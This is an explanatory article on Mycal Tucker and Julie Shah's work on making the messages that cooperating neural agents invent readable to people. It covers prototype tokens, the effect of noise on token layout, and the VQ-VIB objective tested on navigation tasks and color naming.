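# Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah on making the messages that agents invent readable to people

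## Why the messages that trained agents invent are hard for people to read

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks come to exchange messages whose meanings nobody gave them. Researchers give two or more networks, called agents, a task that needs cooperation, open a channel between them, and train them on how well the team does. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) define the setup as one in which the agents have no earlier training and the symbols have "no prescribed meaning at the beginning of the experiment". The networks are usually small, unlike the large language models behind chatbots, which bring a great deal of pretrained knowledge to any exchange (*Beyond tokens*, 2026). The agents often become very good at their task, but a person watching the messages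 usually cannot tell what they mean.

Between 2021 and 2024 Mycal Tucker, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Julie Shah, Tucker's adviser, worked with several colleagues on training methods meant to make such messages easier to understand. A very small example shows why the messages are hard to read.

### A code for three landmarks

Tucker, Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, a 2021 conference paper, placed three landmarks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In each round one landmark is the target. One agent, the speaker, sees which. The other, the listener, does not, and has to go there. The speaker sends a message, the listener moves, and both get the same reward, which shrinks with the listener's distance from the target. (The experiment also added random noise to the messages, but the logic is easier to follow without it.)

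Suppose the speaker has three possible messages, or tokens: 1, 2 and 3. At the start of training, its choice of token is unrelated to the target, and the listener's movements are unrelated to the token. Sometimes, when the target is the top landmark, the speaker happens to send 2 and the listener happens to move up. The reward is high, so the training algorithm adjusts both networks to make the same behavior slightly more likely next time. After enough rounds, 2 means "top", even though nothing in the reward favored 2 over 1 or 3.

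There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match three tokens to three landmarks, and all six earn the full reward. Which one a team learns depends on its random starting weights and early luck. A person who joins the team is in the same position as a listener from a different training run. If all six codes are equally likely, that listener and the speaker agree on every landmark one time in six, on exactly one landmark half the time, and on none one time in three. On average, the listener reaches the right landmark in one round out of three, which is no better than guessing. Ten tokens and ten landmarks allow 3,628,800 codes, and the average success of mismatched partners falls to one in ten, again the same as guessing.

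Researchers often train and test agents with the same partners, a practice called self-play, so testing doesn't reveal the problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, warned that self-play can produce highly specialized conventions that do not carry over to new partners, including people. Agents can form these conventions without a dedicated communication channel. In the cooperative cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents signaled to each other by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

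Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, measured the loss using agents that communicate by drawing strokes. Agents that had practiced only with themselves identified handwritten digits 95% of the time, but only 23% of the time when the drawing came from an agent in another training run (guessing gives 10%). Training in groups of 256 raised the second figure to 90%. Drawings have an advantage over symbolic codes because they can resemble what they stand for, whereas swapping the symbols in a code produces another code that works equally well. Yet even the drawings from the largest groups remained, in Kim's words, "highly abstract to the human eye", so agents can learn to understand unfamiliar agents without their messages becoming readable to people.

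A newcomer needs zero-shot understanding, which means interpreting a message correctly without having encountered it in training. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope (2021) separates two versions of this problem that a human reader can face at once: messages about things the agents have never seen, and messages between agents that have never met.

### What the form of a token leaves out

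Neural networks exchange numbers, so each token has to be a list of numbers. The usual choice is the one-hot token, which has a single 1 and otherwise 0s:

- token 1 = (1, 0, 0)
- token 2 = (0, 1, 0)
- token 3 = (0, 0, 1)

The distance between tokens 1 and 2 is √((1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)²) = √2, or about 1.41. The distances from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3 are also √2, because any two one-hot tokens differ by 1 in exactly two places, however many tokens there are. If two of the landmarks were nearly touching and the third was far away, the tokens would still look the same. Someone who has learned eight tokens out of ten knows only that the other two cover whatever is left over, and has to guess which is which.

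Early neural language models also used one-hot lists, but later techniques such as Word2Vec and GloVe give every word a position, called a word embedding, in a continuous space, where words with similar meanings are often close together. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "cat" is at (0.9, 0.8), "dog" at (0.8, 0.9) and "truck" at (0.1, 0.2). Cat and dog are 0.14 apart, and each is about 1.0 from truck. Someone who sees an unlabeled point at (0.85, 0.8) can guess that it stands for an animal. Tucker and colleagues argued that agent communication was still at the one-hot stage that language processing had moved past, and they proposed prototype tokens, whose positions the agents learn.

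Knowing which messages are close together isn't enough to tell a reader what they mean, though. In an earlier paper, *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) trained a network to copy the internal code that another network used for handwritten digits. At first they showed it only samples of the code, without the matching digits. The copy had the same shape and clusters as the original, but it matched the clusters to the wrong digits. It matched them correctly after the researchers gave it eight examples that each paired an image with its code. A reader of a well-arranged code likewise needs a few labeled examples to start from.

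### Early evidence from reference games

Much of the evidence on what agents' messages mean comes from reference games, which go back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on signaling. The speaker sees a target and sends a message, which the listener must use to pick the target out of several items.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played the game with pairs of photographs drawn from 463 kinds of everyday object. The speaker saw both pictures, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Every version of the team succeeded in at least 99% of test games. Some used only two symbols, which seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things. To see whether the symbols followed human categories such as "weapon" or "mammal", the researchers grouped objects by the symbol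 the speaker used most for them. In the best run, 46% of objects belonged to the majority category of their group, against about 19% by chance, so the symbols overlapped somewhat with human concepts but were far from a vocabulary for them.

The same work included an early test with people. The speaker alternated between playing the game and learning the conventional names of 100 kinds of object, which gave each symbol an English word. Online participants saw two pictures and the speaker's word, and chose the picture they thought the word fitted better. Across 298 pairs, with ten answers each, they chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the pictures did not obviously contain any of the 100 named things, so the speaker had to use its words loosely. For example, it sent "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten participants chose correctly.

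The participants saw the word "dolphin" rather than a raw symbol. The test showed that people can follow a network that uses English words loosely, but it leaves open whether they could read a code with no English in it.

A year later, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) reported a less encouraging result. It used a question-and-answer version of the game with 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees the object, and the questioner is told which two attributes to report, such as color and shape. They exchange single symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner names both values. The researchers trained teams on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three sets of restrictions. Every team scored 100% on the objects it had trained on.

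| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right, new objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code number. Some objects had more than one: 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Such a code cannot describe an object that was not in training. The second setting had one symbol for each attribute and one for each value, but the agents did not use them that way. The answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first, and the same symbols stood for different things in different tasks. The code became compositional only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds. In a compositional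 code, each part keeps its own meaning, as the words "red" and "square" do.

Kottur and colleagues concluded that perfect scores don't show whether a code resembles language, and the table supports that conclusion. But even their best code would be unreadable to a person without a key. In that code, Y asks for the shape, X asks for the color, and 1 means blue if the question was X. These rules are regular enough to learn from a key in a minute, but the choice of symbols is as arbitrary as in the three-landmark game.

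### How the field measures readability

Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 papers and classified what researchers measure. The survey lists four qualities under meaning: grounding (messages tie to things in the environment), compositionality, consistency (a word keeps its literal meaning) and generalization to new cases. Those it lists under use include positive signaling (messages carry information about what the speaker sees or does) and positive listening (messages change what the listener does). It does not list readability by people separately, although interpretable communication is among the field's aims. Grounding probably comes closest, since Peters and colleagues observe that measures of it typically rely on comparison with concepts from human language. An agent code could do well on most of these measures and still mean nothing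 to a human partner.

One remedy the survey describes is to build some human language into training, as Lazaridou's team did with its object names. Another is to decode the messages afterwards. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, still find that few studies address interpretability and that existing approaches require a lot of manual analysis. Their algorithm collects all the messages about images that share an attribute, looks for positions where the symbol is the same throughout that group, and discards positions where it is the same in every message. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes attempts to machine-translate agent codes into English, though the translations sometimes contain hallucinated details. Both methods work on a finished code, whereas Tucker and Shah intervened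 earlier, in the training that produces it.

### Why a robotics group took this up

Tucker came to Shah's Interactive Robotics Group at MIT with a robotics degree and two years at Amazon Robotics, and named the interpretability of AI systems as a main research focus. The group's practical concern was teams of people and machines. The 2020 paper with Zhou compares a robot on such a team to a French driver in England, where either side of the road would work as long as everyone picks the same one. In that paper, the machine had to adapt to people by learning an existing convention from a handful of examples. In the 2021 paper, written with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, Tucker and Shah let agents invent their own tokens and studied what form would help a person follow them.

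For the 2022 method, Tucker and Shah worked with Roger Levy and Noga Zaslavsky, who study human language. The standard of success shifted somewhat, from whether a person on the team understands a message to how closely the agents' language resembles human languages, though this resemblance might well help people understand it. In the doctoral thesis *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks*, submitted in May 2024 with Shah as adviser, Tucker asks how far neural networks learn language in a "human-like" way. The thesis starts from the finding that human vocabularies, such as words for colors, appear close to the best possible compression of many meanings into a few words. The first half presents the 2022 method, which trains agents to weigh task success, shared understanding and simplicity, as a way to get similar behavior from machines.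 The second half tests whether existing language models use sentence structure when they answer questions about ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope."

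## The 2021 method: tokens whose positions the agents learn

Tucker and colleagues justified prototype tokens with an argument about noise. If noise distorts messages, the listener will sometimes mistake one token for another, so the distances between tokens affect the team's reward. Their argument is about robustness, but noise also gives agents a reason to put tokens with similar meanings close together, which would help a human reader.

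### The argument from noise

The argument uses a simple game. The speaker has z tokens, each a list of c numbers between 0 and 1. It sends one, random noise changes every number, and the listener guesses which token it was. Suppose the speaker sends (1, 0, 0) and the listener receives (0.7, 0.4, −0.2). The squared distance from this message to (1, 0, 0) is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.29, compared with 0.89 to (0, 1, 0) and 2.09 to (0, 0, 1). The listener picks the nearest token, (1, 0, 0), which is correct.

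A reward table R gives the value of each guess: R(i, j) is what the team earns if the speaker sent token i and the listener guessed token j. The best set of tokens is the one that earns the most on average, with a listener that always makes the most rewarding guess it can:

expected reward = Σᵢ P(i) × E[R(i, best guess given the noisy message)]

Here P(i) is how often the speaker sends token i, and E is the average over the noise. Tucker and colleagues simplify this in three steps.

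1. They assume that all tokens are equally likely, that a right guess earns 1 and every wrong guess 0, and that there are as many tokens as dimensions (z = c). The reward then depends only on how much probability the listener gives to the right token.
2. Raising that probability is the same as lowering the total probability of the wrong tokens.
3. They assume Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, equally strong in every dimension. Distant tokens are harder to confuse, so they replace the probabilities with distances and look for the tokens that maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Tᵢ − Tⱼ‖², the sum of squared distances between tokens.

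They conclude that one-hot tokens are an optimal solution under these assumptions. The argument for learned tokens is that real tasks often break the assumptions, and the paper's appendix gives two examples with three tokens, three dimensions and a noise level of 0.5.

In one example, confusing tokens 1 and 2 carries no penalty. The researchers placed both tokens at (1, 1, 0) and token 3 at (0, 0, 1). Over 100,000 simulated rounds, the average score was 0.96 with these tokens and 0.91 with one-hot tokens.

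In the other, every mistake is penalized equally, but the speaker sends token 3 only 0.2% of the time. The alternative puts the two common tokens at opposite corners, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the rare one halfway between them. It scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for one-hot. These figures are easy to check because the listener is nearly always choosing between the two common tokens. One-hot tokens are 1.41 apart, so the listener errs when noise pushes the message more than 0.71 toward the wrong one, which happens about 8% of the time. The opposite corners are 1.73 apart, so noise has to push the message more than 0.87, which happens only about 4% of the time.

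Tokens can move together when confusing them does little harm, often because they stand for similar things. In the example with the rare token, however, the position reflects frequency. Token 3 sits between the other two, but its meaning is not between theirs, so a reader who assumed that nearby tokens have similar meanings would be misled.

### One-hot tokens can lose even when the assumptions hold

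The appendix proves only that one-hot tokens are a local optimum, meaning that no small shift in their positions increases the sum of squared distances. A larger rearrangement can increase it. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, keeps all the assumptions and uses four tokens in four dimensions, counting each pair of tokens once.

| Tokens | Sum of squared distances | Right guesses at noise 0.5 |
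| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 (one-hot) | 12 | 82% |
| 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 16 | 85% |
| 0000, 0000, 1111, 1111 | 16 | 49% |

In each dimension, the four one-hot tokens have a single 1 and three 0s, so only three of the six pairs differ there. An even split of two 1s and two 0s makes four pairs differ. With three tokens in three dimensions, no arrangement beats one-hot on this sum, so the problem first appears with four tokens. The second code in the table works like two yes-or-no signals, each sent twice. The listener reads each signal correctly 92% of the time, so it reads both correctly about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92).

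The last code shows that the sum is also a poor measure of how easily the listener confuses tokens. That code scores as high as the second, yet it contains two pairs of identical tokens, and the listener can only guess which token in a pair was meant. A few very large distances can make up for a distance of zero in the sum, but they don't help the listener tell identical tokens apart.

The correction strengthens the case for learned tokens, since one-hot tokens can be a poor choice even in the conditions that were supposed to favor them. It doesn't help much with readability, because when all mistakes are equally bad, the best arrangement of tokens depends only on the noise, and the agents can still assign meanings to the positions arbitrarily.

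### How an agent picks a token and learns where to put it

A prototype agent stores its tokens in a matrix T with one row per token and one column per dimension. To send a message, it does the following.

1. A small neural network turns the agent's observation into a probability πᵢ for each token.
2. The agent adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, whose shape ensures that the agent picks each token exactly as often as its probability says.
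3. It writes the choice as a one-hot list d and multiplies it by T. If d is (0, 1, 0), the product is the second row of T, and the agent sends that row.

A one-hot agent sends d itself, without multiplying it by a matrix. A prototype agent therefore adds only the matrix, which has 27 numbers for nine tokens in three dimensions. The matrix lets designers choose the number of tokens and the length of the message separately, whereas nine one-hot tokens always need nine dimensions. Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that the extra numbers might make learning harder. In these experiments, they kept every coordinate between 0 and 1 so that prototype agents could not overcome the noise just by sending bigger numbers.

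Training is difficult because of the hard choice in step 2. Neural networks learn by measuring how a slight change in each number would affect the result, but a slight change in a score usually leaves the winner the same, and occasionally it flips the choice altogether. Neither gives the network a useful direction. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a way around this. The agent makes the hard choice when it sends the message, but the training algorithm calculates its adjustments as if the agent had sent a soft mixture, in which token i has the weight

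exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), where sᵢ = gᵢ + log πᵢ

The temperature τ sets how evenly the mixture weights the tokens. For tokens with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At 0.1, the value used in the navigation tasks below, the top token gets more than 99.9% of the weight. A low temperature keeps the calculation close to the real choice but makes the adjustments vary more from one message to the next, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026).

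The same process trains the rows of T. If a slightly different position for the token just sent would have earned a higher reward, training moves that token's row a little in that direction. Designers can also fix the positions by hand, as the researchers did in some of their later image experiments.

They trained all teams with MADDPG, a method from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). During training, an extra network called the critic estimates future reward using information about all the agents, and each agent adjusts its behavior to raise the estimate. After training, the agents act without the critic. MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), although many later methods have kept the idea of a shared critic.

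### Three navigation tasks

Tucker and colleagues first tested the tokens on agents that move around a flat, simulated world. Each team was small enough to train in five to ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the researchers scored it over 500 rounds of self-play.

The triangle task is the three-landmark task from the start of the previous section. The messages had nine numbers and a noise level of 0.9. In the 9-points task, nine landmarks stood in three clusters of three, so an agent that went to the wrong landmark lost less reward if it was in the right cluster. The scores below are medians over five training runs, with standard errors in brackets. They are negative because the reward falls with distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better.

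| Task | Numbers per message | Noise in training | Prototype | One-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle, equally likely targets | 9 | 0.9 | −124 (12) | −201 (10) |
| Triangle, one rare target | 9 | 0.9 | −100 (4) | −136 (9) |
| 9 points | 3 | none | −60 (7) | −96 (10) |
| 9 points | 9 | none | −65 (2) | −66 (6) |
| 9 points | 9 | 0.5 | −100 (10) | −132 (2) |

Prototype tokens did clearly better than one-hot tokens in four of the five settings, for different reasons. In the triangle task, each of the three tokens had nine numbers, and the agents used the extra dimensions to move the tokens into distant corners. Three tokens in nine dimensions can all be 2.45 apart (111000000, 000111000 and 000000111, for example), while one-hot tokens are always 1.41 apart. When one target came up only 2% of the time, prototype agents separated the two common targets more reliably, whereas the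 one-hot listener always went to a spot between them. Both results support the noise argument, but they don't involve similar meanings, since the three landmarks are equally far from each other.

In the 9-points task, one-hot agents with three numbers per message had only three tokens for nine landmarks, so they could at best name the cluster. Their training was also unstable, so the researchers used the best saved version from each run, which if anything favored the one-hot agents. With nine numbers and no noise, the two methods tied because the listener could always tell the one-hot tokens apart.

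The noisy version of the 9-points task matters most for readability because some mistakes in it are worse than others, which gives the agents a reason to reflect those differences in their tokens. Tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved closer together, and the three groups of tokens moved apart. The researchers also plotted tokens from a separate run, with three numbers per token and a noise level of 0.3, and found that similar tokens stood for nearby places. A person who knew a few of those tokens could make a sensible guess about the rest.

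However, the noise that produced the clustering also lowered the prototype score from −65 to −100, close to the −96 of the one-hot agents that had only three tokens. Tucker and colleagues concluded that both teams were treating each cluster as a single point. Noise can push related tokens so close together that the listener can no longer tell them apart, and the code then loses detail that a reader might need.

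According to the appendix, the researchers trained agents with noise but evaluated them without it. The noisy rows of the table therefore show how well teams learned under noise. They don't directly measure how often a trained team misreads a distorted message, which is what "robustness to noise" would normally mean. Widely spaced tokens would probably do no worse on such a test, but these scores don't show how large their advantage would be.

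In the third task, called uniform, two landmarks appeared at random places in a square. One agent, the observer, saw both locations. The other, the seeker, knew which landmark was the target and had to reach it, so each had to tell the other something at every step. The discrete teams had only five tokens to describe locations that vary continuously. Teams free to send any three numbers scored −97.8, with a standard error of 3.8. Prototype teams scored −113.6 (3.8) and one-hot teams −111.8 (3.4), so learned positions brought no benefit. Both kinds of discrete team divided the square into a few regions and sent the seeker to a standard spot in each.

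Tucker and colleagues then replaced the observer's messages with mixtures of two tokens, moving from one to the other in steps of 10%. The seeker often responded with a mixture of behaviors. For a message halfway between two tokens, it went to a point halfway between the places those tokens stood for. The seeker had never received such messages in training, so this is a form of zero-shot understanding. This result motivated the researchers' later tests with English phrases.

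The researchers didn't run the mixture test on one-hot agents, because those agents can send only one-hot tokens. But the seeker is a network that accepts any list of numbers, and they could have fed it (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Neural networks tend to respond smoothly to changes in their input, so a one-hot seeker might also have gone to a point in between. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the learned positions.

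### Messages with more than one part

In the 2021 method, each message is a single token. That is enough for nine landmarks, but a code with one token per meaning quickly becomes too large for anyone to learn. If objects have five attributes with ten possible values each, such a code needs 100,000 tokens to cover every kind of object, while a speaker that can combine tokens needs only 50, one for each value of each attribute.

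Agents don't reliably learn to combine tokens on their own. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained pairs of agents to communicate quantities. The agents accurately communicated the quantities they were trained on, but for new ones they typically reused the symbol for the highest number they had learned. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a single speaker developed a compositional code in only 7 of 20 runs. Such codes emerged reliably when several speakers each saw part of the evidence and had to describe it separately.

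Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, changed the training instead. In their method, CELEBI, the speaker describes an image in a sequence of symbols and the listener tries to redraw it after every symbol, which rewards the speaker for putting useful information early. From time to time, a new speaker replaces the old one. It has to get the same final picture from the listener, but it can use different messages to do so. Another training term encourages it to make its messages for different images more distinct.

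Elberg and colleagues measured whether similar images get similar messages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Tucker and colleagues wanted something close to this from token positions, but here the distance between two messages is the number of places where their symbols differ. On pictures of colored 3D shapes, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.292, and the number of symbols the listener needed fell from 10 to 7. On pictures of a robot arm, the full method raised the score from 0.133 to 0.153. These gains are small, and the researchers left interpretability for future work.

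Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, got much stronger results with a method called Composition through Decomposition, which they first presented in 2025. The speaker has a codebook, a finite set of learned vectors much like the rows of T. In the first stage of training, the speaker sees groups of images that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and uses a single vector to describe what they have in common. In the second stage, it describes new combinations by sending several vectors at once.

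On images of colored shapes with four concepts each, the listener identified the right images 99% of the time, compared with 26% when the agents skipped the first stage. Each of the 17 concepts had exactly one vector. On images of two handwritten digits, the listener was right 81% of the time with the first stage and 41% without it. Agents that had trained only on single digits did better on pairs, at 89%. Results on real photographs were weaker.

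A person with a 17-line key could read the messages about shapes, although Carmeli and colleagues did not test this with people. The concepts match human ones largely because the researchers chose them, by grouping the training images by concept and setting the message length to the number of concepts. The vectors for the shapes are well separated, so their positions probably give little hint of which meanings are related. A reader missing several lines of the key would be little better off than with one-hot tokens.

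## The 2022 method: weighing task success, shared understanding and simplicity

The 2021 method changed the form of the tokens but kept the usual training goal, so agents still learned whatever code earned the most reward. The 2022 conference paper *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, by Tucker, Levy and colleagues, changed the goal as well. Its method also rewards agents when the listener can work out what the speaker saw, and penalizes them for every bit they use. Both additions come from research on human vocabularies, and the researchers expected agents under similar pressures to arrive at similar words.

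### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Utility is how well the team does at its task, which in the 9-points task means how close the listener gets to the target. Informativeness is how well a listener could reconstruct what the speaker saw from the message, whatever the task. Complexity is how many bits the messages carry about what the speaker saw. The 9-points task has nine landmarks in three clusters of three. If each landmark is equally likely to be the target, naming it exactly takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, while naming only its cluster takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but leaves the listener to settle for a spot somewhere in that cluster.

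Formally, complexity is the mutual information between the input x and the message c:

I(x; c) = H(c) − H(c | x)

H(c) measures how varied the messages are, and H(c | x) measures how varied they remain once the input is known. Suppose the speaker has two interchangeable tokens for each landmark and picks between them at random. H(c) rises to log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits, but one of those bits comes only from the random choice. The complexity is therefore still 3.2 bits, even though a person would have to learn 18 tokens instead of nine.

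Utility and informativeness often go together, but they can conflict. In the journal version of the work, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), Tucker, Shah and colleagues give the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver how the steering wheel is turned. If the task is to keep the car straight, the most useful words mean "straight" and "veering". The most informative pair splits the circle of possible angles into equal halves, such as left and right. That pair is worse for driving straight, but it would still work if the task changed to making a turn.

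### The Information Bottleneck and human color words

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the Information Bottleneck in 1999 as a general principle for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. Applied to words, it has the speaker and listener together minimize

I(x; c) + β × E[D(m_x ‖ m̂_c)]

Here m_x is the speaker's belief about what it saw. For a color, this is a probability distribution around the target shade, because perception is imprecise. The listener's reconstruction of this belief is m̂_c, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it is from the original. The number β sets the weight of understanding relative to bits. When β is 1 or below, the best system sends no information, because one bit of message can never provide more than one bit of understanding. As β rises, finer distinctions become worth the extra bits.

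Each level of complexity has a maximum possible informativeness, so researchers can check how close a real vocabulary comes to it. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that color naming across languages is close to this limit. The languages also resembled the calculated optimal systems, with β alone controlling the variation between them. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach to two very different kinds of words. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), researchers have since applied it to person systems, spatial demonstratives and tense.

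### The combined objective

Tucker and colleagues added the task reward U to this trade-off. Their agents maximize

λ_U × E[U] − λ_I × E[D(m_x ‖ m̂_c)] − λ_C × I(x; c)

The researchers choose the three weights. If λ_C dominates, the agents communicate nothing. If λ_I dominates, the speaker describes everything it sees, in more detail than most tasks need or a person can easily follow. If λ_U dominates, the agents settle on a code that fits the training task but may be useless for other tasks.

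In the nine-landmark example, giving each cluster a single name saves about 1.6 bits. The agents gain from the simpler code once λ_C × 1.6 is greater than the weighted loss in reward and reconstruction.

### How VQ-VIB works

The team's training method, the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB), joins a technique for limiting the information in continuous messages to one for learning a finite codebook of vectors. In each round:

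1. The speaker's network turns the input into the center and spread of a Gaussian.
2. The speaker draws a random point z from that Gaussian.
3. It sends the codebook vector nearest to z.
4. A decoder network guesses the input from the message, while the listener uses the message to act.

Suppose two codebook vectors lie on a line at 0 and 2, so the border between them is at 1. If the Gaussian is centered at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the speaker sends the vector at 0 about 66% of the time and the one at 2 about 34%.

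The 2021 prototype agents ignored a token's position when choosing it, whereas a VQ-VIB speaker draws a random point and chooses the token nearest to it. When noise in the draw changes the choice, the speaker usually picks a neighboring token, so this internal noise probably brings similar meanings together, as noise in the channel did in 2021.

Calculating the objective exactly is impractical for large problems, so training uses two bounds. The bound for informativeness assumes that the speaker's uncertainty is Gaussian:

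E[D(m_x ‖ m̂_c)] ≤ ½ E[‖x − x̂‖²] + constant

The decoder's guess is x̂, so training only has to reduce the squared error between the input and the guess. Tucker, Levy and colleagues give the proof in *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*. It restricts the listener to a single Gaussian belief, although the ideal listener would hold a mixture of several, so the bound may be loose. But they suggest that the simpler listener may be closer to how people think.

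For complexity, the bound is

I(x; c) ≤ I(x; z) ≤ E[D(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))]

The speaker computes the message from z, so the message can't carry more information about the input than z does. The last term is the average divergence between the speaker's Gaussian, q(z | x), and a standard Gaussian, which has center 0 and variance 1. In one dimension, with center μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If every input produces the standard Gaussian, the divergence is zero and the message carries no information about the input. A Gaussian with center 2 and variance 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.7 nats, or 3.9 bits.

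Raising λ_C therefore increases the penalty on distant, narrow Gaussians. They move toward the center and widen until they overlap, and the speaker can no longer keep all its tokens distinct. The distinctions that matter least for reward and reconstruction disappear first, so tokens for similar inputs merge. The codebook stays the same size, but the speaker uses fewer of its tokens. When several codes are equally good, a small additional penalty favors the one with the fewest tokens, which discourages the synonyms that the complexity measure does not penalize.

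### Results in the navigation tasks

Tucker and colleagues tested the method on the 9-points and uniform tasks, allowing the speaker one message at the start of each round. For every type of speaker, teams learned faster and got higher reward when informativeness had a higher weight. Raising λ_C made the speaker divide the space into fewer, larger regions. At the same complexity, VQ-VIB teams got higher reward than one-hot or prototype teams. With 100 codebook vectors in the uniform task, they did nearly as well as teams that could send any numbers. The larger codebook helped even when messages carried less than log₂ 9 bits, which nine tokens could in principle have carried.

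The prototype agents in this comparison differed slightly from those of 2021. To limit their complexity, the researchers added Gaussian noise after the speaker had picked its token. VQ-VIB adds noise before the choice and sends a clean token, so the prototype listener probably had a harder task. The complexity figures are also approximate. Tucker and colleagues explain that their navigation plots show the training bound, which can overstate the true number of bits.

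### The color game

The strongest evidence on how humanlike the agents' communication is comes from a reference game with 330 color chips from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialized societies name the chips. The speaker and listener agents never saw human color words. The speaker saw a slightly distorted version of the target color and sent one of 330 tokens. The listener then had to pick the target from two colors.

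The researchers trained five teams of each kind from different random starting points. They began with little or no complexity penalty, then raised λ_C step by step, so each team produced a series of increasingly simple naming systems. For each human language, they found the most similar system the agents had produced and measured how much the two differed. They also measured efficiency loss, the distance from the Information Bottleneck limit. Lower values are better on both measures.

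| Naming systems | Dissimilarity to human naming | Efficiency loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VQ-VIB, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, utility alone | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Calculated optimum, no task reward | 0.18 | 0 |

One-hot agents named colors in as human-like a way as VQ-VIB agents, so the resemblance comes from the objective rather than the continuous space. That makes sense, because mutual information depends on which colors share a token and not on where the tokens lie. In the 2025 version, Tucker and colleagues again found that one-hot agents did about as well as VQ-VIB agents when trained with the informativeness and complexity terms. The main table lists 0.151 for VQ-VIB and 0.42 for one-hot, but those one-hot agents trained without the two terms.

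The continuous space improved utility, meaning that VQ-VIB agents picked the target more reliably than one-hot agents at the same complexity. It also gave the tokens a meaningful layout. At higher complexity they formed a circle of hues, with black and white in the middle. In the workshop paper *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Tucker, Shah and colleagues compared the distance between tokens with the distance between the colors they stood for. The r², the share of variation that a straight line explains, was 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for one-hot.

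The one-hot figure looks surprisingly high for a code in which all different tokens are equally far apart. This is most likely because some pairs of colors share a token, and for those pairs both distances are small or zero. If so, a code scores roughly 0.76 for having sensible categories, and only the rise to 0.97 shows the benefit of the layout.

The score of 0.42 for utility alone partly reflects a lack of variety, because those agents settled in a narrow range of complexity, while teams that passed through many levels offered each language many more systems to match. The 0.16 is also hardly better than the 0.18 (standard deviation 0.10) scored by the calculated optimum, which ignores the task, so there is little sign that the task reward made the names more human.

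The agents had to invent their own color categories, but their input already reflected human judgments of which colors are similar. They saw each color as a point in CIELAB, a space in which distances roughly match how different colors look to people, and the reconstruction error was a distance in that space.

### Other ways to get human-like color names

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues obtained efficient color names from a similar game without any informativeness or complexity term. Instead, they varied how different the two colors had to be. When the colors could be more alike, the agents developed somewhat more complex systems. All 60 successful games produced systems close to the Information Bottleneck limit and roughly within the human range of complexity.

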